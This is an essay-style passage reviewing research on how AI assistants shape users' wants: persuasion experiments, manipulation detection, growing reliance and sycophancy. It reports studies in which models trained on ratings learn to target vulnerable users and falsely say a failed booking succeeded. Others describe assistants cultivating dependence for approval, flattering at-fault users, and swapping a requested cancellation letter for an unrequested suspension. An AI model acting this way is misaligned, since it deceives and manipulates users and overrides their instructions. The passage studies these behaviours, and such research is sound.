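Taking away a system's incentive to change people doesn't stop it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a simulation of a content recommender, where users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. To remove the incentive, they treated users' preferences as delicate and trained the recommender on path-specific objectives. Preferences then drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. They drifted somewhat even when the recommender picked topics at random.

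Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare something stable to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hear arguments from many sides, but a tired person's eating habits seem less so. Some side effects are also systematic. If the content that most interests a certain reader also radicalises him, a recommender that only tries to interest him will radicalise him, even though it gains nothing from the change.

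For this reason, Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, on which an objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy makes the person develop differently than she would have if the system had done nothing, whether or not the system benefits from the difference. This covers the radicalised reader, but it also covers much ordinary help, such as when a good language teacher leaves her pupils wanting to read books they would otherwise never have opened.

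This objection shows that an assistant can't treat a request as unshaped just because it had nothing to gain from shaping it, but incentives still matter. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A system that influences people by accident has no reason to search for the most vulnerable ones, or to find a new approach when somebody mutes its prompts. Removing the incentive therefore prevents an especially dangerous kind of influence, though a great deal of other influence remains.

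A limit that applied only to the AI system's training would also miss influence from other sources. Kanwal and Tran separate an AI system's actions from the way its designers present information and options. Even if developers trained Maya's assistant to gain nothing from her habits, the provider's marketing staff could still schedule a prompt for seven every evening.

Choosing a baseline is a harder problem, because nearly every proposal here compares the system's effects with one. Doing nothing is easy to define for Bob's machine but not for an assistant that Maya uses all day, since without it she might have spent her evenings looking at advertisements for takeaways. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues take the default to be what a recommender based on users' votes would show, and call this choice somewhat arbitrary. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as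 a possible baseline. They also say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where someone's preferences are already heading towards harm, as with addiction.

Whoever chooses the baseline can also keep influence from showing up in the measurement. If Maya's provider compares this year's assistant with last year's, and both sent the same evening prompts, the prompts will have no measured effect. So the provider shouldn't choose the baseline alone, at least when it profits from the result. Maya could set part of it by saying which changes she would welcome, for example that the assistant may push her towards her language course but not towards buying more food. Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to express such wishes about one's own future wants, and they suggest adding one. But the system would then rely on Maya to decide in advance which wants she would welcome, and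 she might change her mind, as Alice did.

A limit on incentives is a good rule for developers because they can apply it before any request arrives and without knowing what Maya is thinking. But it is a poor test of whether her order carries authority. If the provider trained the assistant to sell subscriptions, the incentive was present in all five versions of her story, including the one in which she checked a sound argument and agreed with it. Cancelling her order in that version would do little to protect her. And if the seller made the false countdown, the assistant may have no bad incentive, but Maya still needs to be told that the price will be the same tomorrow.

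## Whether argument can be separated from exploitation in practice

On most of the views so far, Maya's assistant may act on a want that a sound argument produced, but acting on one that a trick produced is objectionable. This distinction only helps if somebody can tell the two apart. That looks easy in the five versions of her case, but a fifteen-minute conversation with an AI system is harder to classify, because the system can mix true facts, doubtful claims, flattery and a hidden commercial aim. Researchers have run large experiments on such conversations, and several of the results count against the idea that argument and exploitation affect people in recognisably different ways.

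### Whether manipulative tactics add anything

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured the process of manipulation separately from its outcome in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They treat the process as harmful in itself because it undermines a person's ability to reason, even if it doesn't change her mind or behavior. To measure the process, they counted the AI system's replies that contained at least one of eight cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and attempts to make someone doubt her perception. To measure the outcome, they recorded whether people changed their minds and whether they acted on the change.

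The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or stated a preference between two invented health supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told one version of the model not to deceive anyone or make up facts, and told the other to use manipulative cues. Afterwards, participants could back their view with a petition or part of a cash bonus.

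| Outcome | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on the policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition for the promoted side | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Moved most of the money to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked bonus money on the investment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
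| Gave up bonus money to try the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The figures for changing sides, funds and supplements cover only people who began by favouring the other option.

The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. There, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies with a cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but no outcome differed significantly between the two versions of the model. In finance, the instruction strengthened more people's existing preferences (49% against 42%) but had no other significant effect. In health, however, the manipulative version won over significantly more people than either the other version or the cards.

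The instruction to manipulate may have shifted health choices simply by making the model more engaging. Participants found the less manipulative health model dull and repetitive, and they rated its knowledge at 2.78 out of 5, against 3.32 for the manipulative version. Results also varied by cue. People tended to change less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more when the model maligned an outside group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and a model may well appeal to guilt when it is already failing to persuade.

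None of this means that manipulation is harmless. If manipulation is hidden influence, both versions of Gemini manipulated people, because both pursued a goal that was hidden from them. The study compares hidden influence that uses many recognisable tactics with hidden influence that uses few, and the extra tactics mostly added little. An observer who looked only for guilt trips and false deadlines would miss much of what influenced people.

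Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain seek everyday advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it, and in others it had a benign aim or none. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers scored the transcripts with four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which produced nine measures. Only one, a rating of general persuasiveness rather than manipulation, correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, with a correlation of 0.137.

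Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's change directly, with weak but real correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. The typical error was 20 to 22 points. People's actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average change for everybody would have been nearly as accurate.

Experiments without human participants give much neater results. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models advise simulated users in 1,000 scenarios. The users' resistance fell closely as the models' manipulation scores rose (a correlation of about −0.89). But GPT-4o both played the users and judged the conversations, so the result may reflect how language models portray manipulation more than how people respond to it.

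### Persuasion by volume

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) investigated what else persuades people if tactics matter so little. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

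Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the bare instruction to persuade. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

People seemed to respond to evidence more than to psychological technique, which looks like good news for argument, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that whatever made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. Overall, they rated 81% of the 466,769 claims they checked as accurate. When they asked a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the combinations of model, training and instructions that they estimated to be most persuasive, nearly 30% of the claims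 were inaccurate.

The falsehoods seem more like a by-product of making so many claims than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up its facts, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

Later experiments also suggested that quantity helps AI systems persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems moved political attitudes by about 14 points relative to a control group that chatted with an AI system about something non-political. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues for hours and could win up to £1,000, moved them by 8.3 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation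 instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

The listeners were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had "lied or made things up". Their sense of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

These findings weaken the main reason for trusting arguments, which was that Maya could inspect every step. The argument about her free evenings has about three steps, but hardly anyone could inspect 37 claims in a conversation of around 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of objections. Their data can't show why the number of claims matters. If more claims raise the chance that one matters to the listener, the AI is still arguing,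 but if people take the number itself as a sign of a strong case, the AI is closer to exploiting a bias. The same transcript could persuade one reader in the first way and another in the second.

### Arguing for the truth and against it

AI persuasion is easiest to defend when a model uses evidence to talk somebody out of a false belief. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports conversations of this kind, as well as others in which the model argued for a conspiracy theory.

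Arguing for the truth had some advantage, since belief shifted by 40 points or more for 16% of the people whose model argued against the theory, but for only 7% of those whose model argued for it. It seems that a false case can persuade many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while a true case sometimes makes a person abandon the theory almost entirely. On average, though, the two kinds of conversation changed belief by similar amounts, with a difference of about 1.5 points that was not significant. Both also affected belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned.

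A person's changing her mind after hearing evidence doesn't show that the evidence was good. If Maya's assistant persuades her that a subscription will free her evenings, her agreement does little to confirm that it will. Someone has to check the claim separately, and the assistant can usually do that better than she can.

### Sponsors behind the conversation

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied shopping, which is closer to Maya's situation than political opinions are. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book that they would actually receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better for the participants than the others, and somebody choosing blindly would have picked one 20% of the time.

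| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

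The accuracy figure is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero, and most people in the persuasion conditions noticed none. Among those whose chatbot had instructions to persuade but no labels, only 22.3% reported any bias, though those who did usually identified the promoted books.

The chatbot that listed sponsored books first is one of the few tests here of presentation alone. It changed the order of the books but not their descriptions, and its modest effect did not differ significantly from that of the search page. Talking people into a book had a much larger effect. In the political experiments of 2025, one strategy came nearer to reframing by presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, but it persuaded people less than the bare instruction did. Neither result should reassure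 Maya much about £1.33 a day, because none of these experiments changed only the wording of a fact. She needs a comparison between an assistant that quotes the monthly price and one that quotes the daily price in otherwise identical conversations.

Concealment also made the chatbot less effective. The concealed version steered fewer people than the version that labeled the sponsored books, though it should have steered the most if hidden influence gets its power from being hidden. Perhaps a model that has to avoid notice also has to promote the books less strongly. The concealed version still persuaded nearly twice as many people as the search page.

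Noticing an influence may not be enough to resist it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), an AI shopping assistant subtly steered people towards one of two products before a hypothetical purchase. It shifted their preferences, and the results were the same for people who noticed the steering.

### What happens when people find out

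Salvi and colleagues also tested something close to what several views recommend for Maya, telling her the truth and asking again. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions, so people the chatbot had steered seemed to value their choices as much as anyone else. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion condition, and by a little over one point among people who had used the search page.

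Most of those who had kept their books therefore stood by them, which counts in favour of their choices if reflective endorsement is enough. But the alternative was a dollar, not another book. Someone might keep a thriller she would never have picked on her own because almost any thriller is worth more than a dollar to her. The researchers would have had to let people return to the catalogue to find out whether the steering still mattered. An assistant that asks Maya again should likewise show her the other meal services, since a choice between this subscription and nothing leaves most of the steering in place.

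Earlier and more detailed disclosure seems to help more. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden aim. For 238 of them, the interface warned that the agent could be manipulative, marked manipulative passages, and explained how each tactic worked and which aim it served. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the agent's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people without the disclosures. But the disclosures lowered people's opinion of the agent's ethics more than their intention to act on its advice. People who saw the disclosures still went along with the agent without resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%.

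The interface also had access to the agent's own plan, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. It read each tactic from that plan because identifying tactics from the text alone had proved unreliable. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. Akbulut and colleagues had the same problem. Their AI judge labelled clear examples with about 95% accuracy, but on borderline replies, experts agreed only weakly with the judge, and their agreement with lay people was no better than chance. If people who study manipulation can't agree on which sentences are manipulative, Maya can't be expected to pick them out while deciding about dinner.

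The experiment also does not establish that disclosure taught anyone to separate argument from exploitation, because it did not include an honest agent shown with the same warnings. People may have learned to discount the manipulative passages, or they may just have stopped trusting the agent, in which case the warnings would have made them ignore good advice too.

### Changed beliefs and changed wants

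Most of these experiments measured what people believed or which policies they supported, but people make requests because of what they want. Maya could believe that the subscription is good value without wanting it, or want it badly while knowing that it is poor value.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both attitudes and actions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in one experiment and 19.7 points higher in the other than among people who had discussed something neutral. But the models that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type,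 the correlation between the two effects was 0.05.

Information accounted for much of the difference. In one experiment, an instruction to use facts had nearly three times the effect of other instructions on people's support, but about the same effect on signing. In the other experiment, information was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, raising them by 16.2 points. A mixed strategy that could also use emotion, anticipated regret and requests for gradually larger commitments raised them by 23.7 points.

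These data only partly support the idea that facts change beliefs while other techniques change wants. If that idea were right, it would be bad news for a request-anchored design, because a provider that rewarded its assistant for orders would be pushing it away from information and towards techniques that are harder to defend. However, all eight strategies won signatures, and the numbers they won were so similar that a correlation with attitudes would have been hard to detect. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. They may have wanted the petition to succeed all along and needed only a prompt, as Maya would have if she had settled on her meal service before she saw the countdown. If so, the AI produced the action without shaping the want behind it.

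Decisions that cost money are better evidence of what people want, though still imperfect. In the Google DeepMind study, talking to the AI made people more willing to stake bonus money on an investment, but not to pay for a supplement, even when the manipulative version had changed which supplement they preferred. The effect on charitable giving was larger. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and had an AI system or a professional fundraiser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either. The AI's effect on political attitudes also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again after five to ten months.

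Even a short-lived want can matter, since Maya only has to want the subscription long enough to order it. But if much of an AI system's influence fades on its own, waiting is more useful than it first seemed, at least for orders that are difficult to cancel.

It also matters which want has changed. If Maya learns how long the meals take to cook, she should stop wanting the subscription but still want free evenings. Correcting her beliefs can in principle undo an influence that works through them. But if an assistant made her care less about free evenings, no fact about cooking times could reverse that change. None of these experiments corrected a false belief and then checked whether the want it supported went away, so they can't distinguish the two kinds of change.

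### Consequences for the two views

If manipulation cancels a request's authority, these results favour defining manipulation by how the shaper chooses its words. People respond in much the same way to accurate and inaccurate claims, so their responses are a poor guide to how they were influenced. Differences in the shaper's aims and instructions are far easier to detect. The bookshop chatbot, for example, had instructions to recommend whatever the random draw had marked as sponsored. On Klenk's account, manipulation is indifference to whether an influence reveals reasons, so that policy would be manipulative even if every sentence the chatbot wrote was true. Applying Renzo's account requires showing that the influence interfered with a reader's response to her reasons, which neither the reader nor a trained observer seems able to do reliably.

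The experiments offer less support for the hidden-influence account. Susser and colleagues expected people to adjust for influences they know about, but the shoppers who noticed the steering didn't, and more than half of the people who saw "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book. One could fairly reply that a label reveals who is paying but not how the chatbot is influencing the buyer, and the stronger results from line-by-line disclosure support this reply. But openness would then require much more than a notice on the screen.

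Relying on formation history raises a different difficulty. The experiments suggest that people often go along with an influence even when an interface points it out, so the lack of resistance that Christman's original test looks for is weak evidence that the formation process went well. The test must therefore rely mainly on his requirement that nothing inhibit reflection, and 37 claims in a quarter of an hour may inhibit reflection without any trickery.

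Colburn's test, whether an influence would still explain the want once the person knew about it, is easier to study. Disclosure experiments roughly approximate it, with mixed results. Learning about the influence removed most of the average belief change in one experiment, but reduced people's attachment to their books by only a few points in the other. Disclosure may undo beliefs more easily than choices, or it may work only if it comes before someone has decided. The experiments differ in too many respects to tell which.

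Maya's assistant should therefore argue briefly, offering a few claims relevant to her own aims, including those that count against the subscription, and giving her time to check them. A longer and faster case might win her agreement more often, but that agreement would give the assistant less authority to act.

### An experiment that could test the distinction

Researchers could test the distinction more directly by varying the quality of the reasons an assistant gives. They could recruit people who are choosing a meal service and first learn enough about their needs to know which of them a particular subscription would suit. They would then randomly assign each person to one of three assistants. One argues from true and complete information, another uses false deadlines and selective facts, and the third only takes orders.

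If honest argument works through reasons, it should raise orders mainly among people whom the subscription suits, perhaps from 20% to 50%, and hardly at all among the rest. Exploitation should raise orders in both groups. If the honest and manipulative assistants had the same effects on both groups, it would be much harder to claim that people respond to arguments differently than to manipulation, and the case against manipulation would have to depend entirely on the shaper's conduct.

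To separate beliefs from wants, the researchers would ask people what they thought the service was like and, separately, how much they would pay for it. A week later they would explain what the assistant had done, correct any false beliefs, and let everyone choose again from all the services. Some people who had dealt with the honest assistant would receive an equally stern warning about it. If they abandoned their orders as readily as people deceived by the other assistant, the warnings would be making people suspicious without helping them tell the honest assistant from the deceptive one.

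Even a clear result would apply only to groups. If honest argument raised orders from 20% to 50% among people the subscription suited, about 30 of every 50 orders would be due to the argument, but no one could tell from the orders which 30.

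## Whether habit and later approval make a want one's own

The conversations in the persuasion experiments lasted minutes. Maya's evening prompts built her habit over three months, and no single evening stands out as the one when something went wrong. If the assistant asked her now whether she likes ordering meals, she would probably say yes and mean it.

Philosophers who judge a want by whether the person endorses it tend to accept that answer. Frankfurt accepted a person's approval of a desire even if somebody else had deliberately produced it, and a habit seems much more innocent than that. Those who judge a want by how it formed are more hesitant, because the months that produced the habit may also have produced her approval of it. But they can't reject a want just because it came from repetition, since plenty of people gradually came to love running by going out every morning.

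So both sides need to know what the repetition changed in Maya, and whether her approval is evidence of anything beyond the habit.

### Wanting, deferring and being able

Repeated use of an assistant can change what Maya wants, how much she defers to it, and what she can do without it. She may come to prefer the service's food to her own. Or she may still want a decent dinner and a free evening, but no longer check whether the assistant's suggestion provides them. Or she may forget how to plan a week's cooking, even if her wants and her deference to the assistant haven't changed.

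Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later he follows it turn by turn and couldn't find the way alone, though his destinations haven't changed.

Neither deference nor lost skill is bad in itself. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that people who gained satellite navigation and lost the ability to steer by the stars are no less in charge of their lives. They also note that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts delegation as harmless when the delegate is reliable and people need the displaced skill only in limited contexts.

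Maya's loss of skill does affect how much we can learn from her approval, though. If cooking has become slow and stressful for her, she may prefer ordering because cooking is now hard, just as the fox decided the grapes were sour because he couldn't reach them.

Skills can suffer quickly. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, which had 585 participants, the group given the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the group that worked alone throughout. People who had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. This comparison is weaker evidence because participants chose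 how to use the assistant. Each session lasted only about 15 minutes, so the experiment can't establish a lasting loss.

Counting requests wouldn't reveal such a loss. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's later unaided performance depended more on how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked for help. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) adds that studies of reliance over time have examined whether people rely on AI appropriately, but not whether they can still reason without it.

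People sometimes feel growing deference as a loss, though Oberman assumes they don't. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) associated dependence on chatbots with falling confidence and a sense that their abilities were wasting away. Maya might notice the same decline in her cooking and still order food.

### A model of growing reliance

Oberman's model concerns deference. It tracks reliance, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the assistant's advice without separate judgement. Some messages cultivate reliance, for instance by flattering the person or encouraging dependence, and reliance fades when those messages stop. If ε_t is reliance in round t, then

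ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ)ε_t + η(1 − ε_t),

where δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round and η is how strongly the message cultivates it. The factor (1 − ε_t) slows growth as less independent behaviour remains.

Suppose Maya ignores the assistant at first, each evening's prompt has a strength of η = 0.10, and her reliance fades by 5% each evening (δ = 0.05). After one evening her reliance is 0.10. After two it is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.185. If the prompts continue, it approaches η/(η + δ) = 0.10/0.15, or two-thirds. She then does what the assistant suggests, without separate thought, on about two evenings in three.

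An assistant has a reason to cultivate reliance if its developers reward it for approval. Oberman assumes that a person who relies on the assistant second-guesses its answers less and so rates the same answer more highly. A message that cultivates reliance is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so it earns less approval now, but it raises approval a little in every later round.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many rounds are left. In Oberman's worked example, which uses different numbers from Maya's, a cultivating message lowers approval by 0.1 and raises reliance from zero to 0.01. Each unit of reliance adds one unit of approval per round, reliance doesn't fade during a session, and the assistant values each round at 95% of the one before. In a session of fifteen rounds, a cultivating message at the start adds about 0.097 over the other fourteen, which is less than the initial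 loss. In a session of sixteen rounds, it adds about 0.102. So the best policy is to answer plainly in the shorter session and to cultivate reliance in the longer one, although the reward is the same in both.

Oberman calls the update rule a caricature, and the numbers are illustrative, so there is no reason to expect trouble at exactly the sixteenth message of a real conversation. But the example shows how an assistant that passes every test in short sessions could behave differently in a long relationship. The model can also be used to compare safeguards.

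| Safeguard | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking at launch that reliance is low | Limits nothing once the conversations begin | A patient enough assistant can raise reliance almost to 1 |
| Capping reliance from outside the conversation | Limits how much control the person loses to the assistant | The assistant may still gain by building reliance up to the cap |
| Resetting the relationship at regular intervals | Removes the incentive to cultivate, if the intervals are short enough | Reliance can still be high within a session |

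Neither a cap nor a reset undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed or restores lost skills. A cap also limits good advice along with bad, and a reset loses useful continuity. Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, which suits rapport that depends on what the assistant remembers. But Maya's habit is in her own memory, so wiping the assistant's might do little, and she would need a break from the prompts instead.

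The model doesn't cover changes in what people want, which Oberman leaves for future work. It also doesn't cover people who use advice to form their own plan, like a driver who infers from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and picks a third road. The model still gives a reason to distrust approval, because if reliance alone raises ratings, Maya's ratings could rise for months without the assistant's suggestions getting any better.

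### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of harmful influence in real use. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, during one week of December 2025. They searched for three kinds of distortion:

- Reality distortion affects what a person believes. In severe cases, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.
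- Value judgement distortion affects what a person thinks good or right. Some users asked whether a partner was abusive, or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and accepted the assistant's verdict.
- Action distortion affects what a person does. Some users had the assistant write their messages to a romantic interest, sent them word for word, and came back for the next one.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's own values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 cases a day at a hundred million daily conversations. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Maya's dinners would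 probably not count, because the classification treats help with low-stakes tasks as harmless.

The users were seldom passive. They typically asked for the verdict or the script, and they rarely pushed back.

To find out whether people liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. When there were signs that a distortion had actually happened, ratings were still above average if the user had adopted a false belief, but well below average if an action or a value judgement had gone against the user's own values.

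That contrast is less informative than it looks, because the researchers identified distorted actions and value judgements partly by expressions of regret. They would not have counted someone who sent the same message and never regretted it, so the dissatisfaction among the users they did count is unsurprising.

In one group of about 50 cases, Claude drafted or coached messages that users then sent to partners, relatives and people they were dating. Many soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In a similar-sized group, users had adopted elaborate false beliefs and acted on them, losing money or relationships, and most of them went on believing. A person can regret an influence only if some of her judgement remains free of it, so the people most affected may be the least likely to complain.

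### What the transcripts cannot show

Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not count regret if someone regretted a message a week later and never told Claude. Their figures for actual distortion are therefore probably too low. They also did not know what users had valued beforehand. A woman who asks for a verdict on her boyfriend and then leaves him may have let Claude's judgement replace her own, or she may have decided months ago and wanted some encouragement.

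The ratings have no comparison group either, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that helped them work out their own view. High approval might mean that flattery raises ratings or, as the researchers acknowledge, that many people truly want somebody else to decide. People who rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

Causation is just as hard to establish. Actual distortion was more common among users who seemed vulnerable or who treated the assistant as an authority. But a person going through a painful breakup may defer more, write worse messages and regret more of what she does, whether or not she uses an AI system.

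Regret is also ambiguous, because people may regret the result or the loss of their own voice. Many of the messages that users disowned had ended in rejection or a quarrel. If the other person had replied warmly, the same words might have seemed like excellent advice. To separate the two kinds of regret, researchers would have to ask people before they learned how the message was received.

### When developers reward approval

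Approval becomes worse evidence once developers train a system to win it. Williams and Carroll started from a model with ordinary safety training and trained it further on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their models learned to single out the few users they could manipulate, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one setting, a user asks the model to book a trip, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a bad rating when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who gave the false confirmation a thumbs up would be sincere, even though no trip had been booked.

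Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations with another AI model worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show how such ratings can change a model's behaviour but not how many real people would give them.

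The effects can also reach people who never rewarded flattery. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which readers had already voted on whether the writer was at fault. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of these validation-seeking users in training, the share of at-fault writers whom the model judged not at fault rose by about three to four percentage points.

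Asking for honesty did not measurably protect writers. The share of at-fault writers the model cleared rose by 11 percentage points among those who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who made no request. The model could distinguish the two kinds of writer as well as before, but it was more likely to side with either. When the training revealed each user's goal, the model flattered mostly those who wanted it.

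If Maya asks whether ordering every night is a good idea, the assistant might say yes because other users rated that kind of answer highly. Her approval of the habit would then depend partly on their ratings. Removing user ratings from training might not prevent this, since *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports conflicting evidence on whether models flatter people before any training on feedback.

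### When the assistant holds on to the habit

An assistant that remembers its users also forms expectations about them. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, uses "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant lets its picture of a user override her present instruction without her permission. Protecting people from shaped requests by giving weight to what they wanted earlier carries this risk.

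The user's permission makes the difference when an assistant refuses a request. Yang describes a programmer who was trying to learn and told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code for him. When he later asked for complete code, it declined, and he was delighted. In another case, a user asked for one last image prompt, and the assistant refused, listing the day's earlier "final" attempts and calling the requests procrastination, though nobody had asked it to monitor them.

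Yang tested six models in conversations where the user played an executive who had removed an employee. After ten rounds of discussion, the executive reversed course and asked for a letter or announcement to match. One model supplied the document in 4 of 45 runs and another in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same instructions with no prior conversation, they complied every time. The models didn't always follow the instruction when they supplied a document, since 71 of the 197 documents contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies or conciliatory phrases.

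Another experiment, with 360 people and scripted assistant replies, is directly relevant to later approval. Participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment and wrote a letter supporting it with the assistant's help. After another investor pulled out, they chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant wrote that letter for 60 of them. For another 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the change.

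In the second group, 45 people sent the suspension letter and seven sent a real cancellation. They were no more likely than the first group to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision. When Yang asked afterwards what they wanted, 42 of the 60 chose suspension. This is limited evidence that they approved of what the assistant had done, because 26 of the 60 people whose assistant had obeyed also ended up preferring suspension. The substitution therefore accounts for perhaps 16 of the 42.

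Even the people who would have changed their minds anyway had not asked for a suspension letter. Their later agreement may mean they have nothing to complain about, but it doesn't make the assistant's letter the one they requested. Of the 45 people who sent the letter, 11 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

Maya might ask to cancel her subscription, and the assistant, knowing how regularly she orders, might pause it instead. She might well be content with that a month later, but the assistant should still have cancelled the subscription.

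### What approval and regret can prove

Maya's approval is weakest as evidence that the want is her own when she gives it to the assistant that built the habit, while the prompts are still arriving. She might approve because she likes the food, because she relies on the assistant, or because she has no other plan for dinner. Her approval is stronger evidence if she knows who started the prompts and why, has spent some time without them, and could manage without the service.

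How much each condition matters depends on what has changed. If she only defers more, her approval may show that she is happy to let the assistant choose, which people may reasonably do. Still turning down a suggestion now and then is better evidence of this than her saying so. If she has lost the ability to cook, her approval is weak evidence that the provider did her any good, but her order still has authority, just as a driver who has forgotten the way is still entitled to directions.

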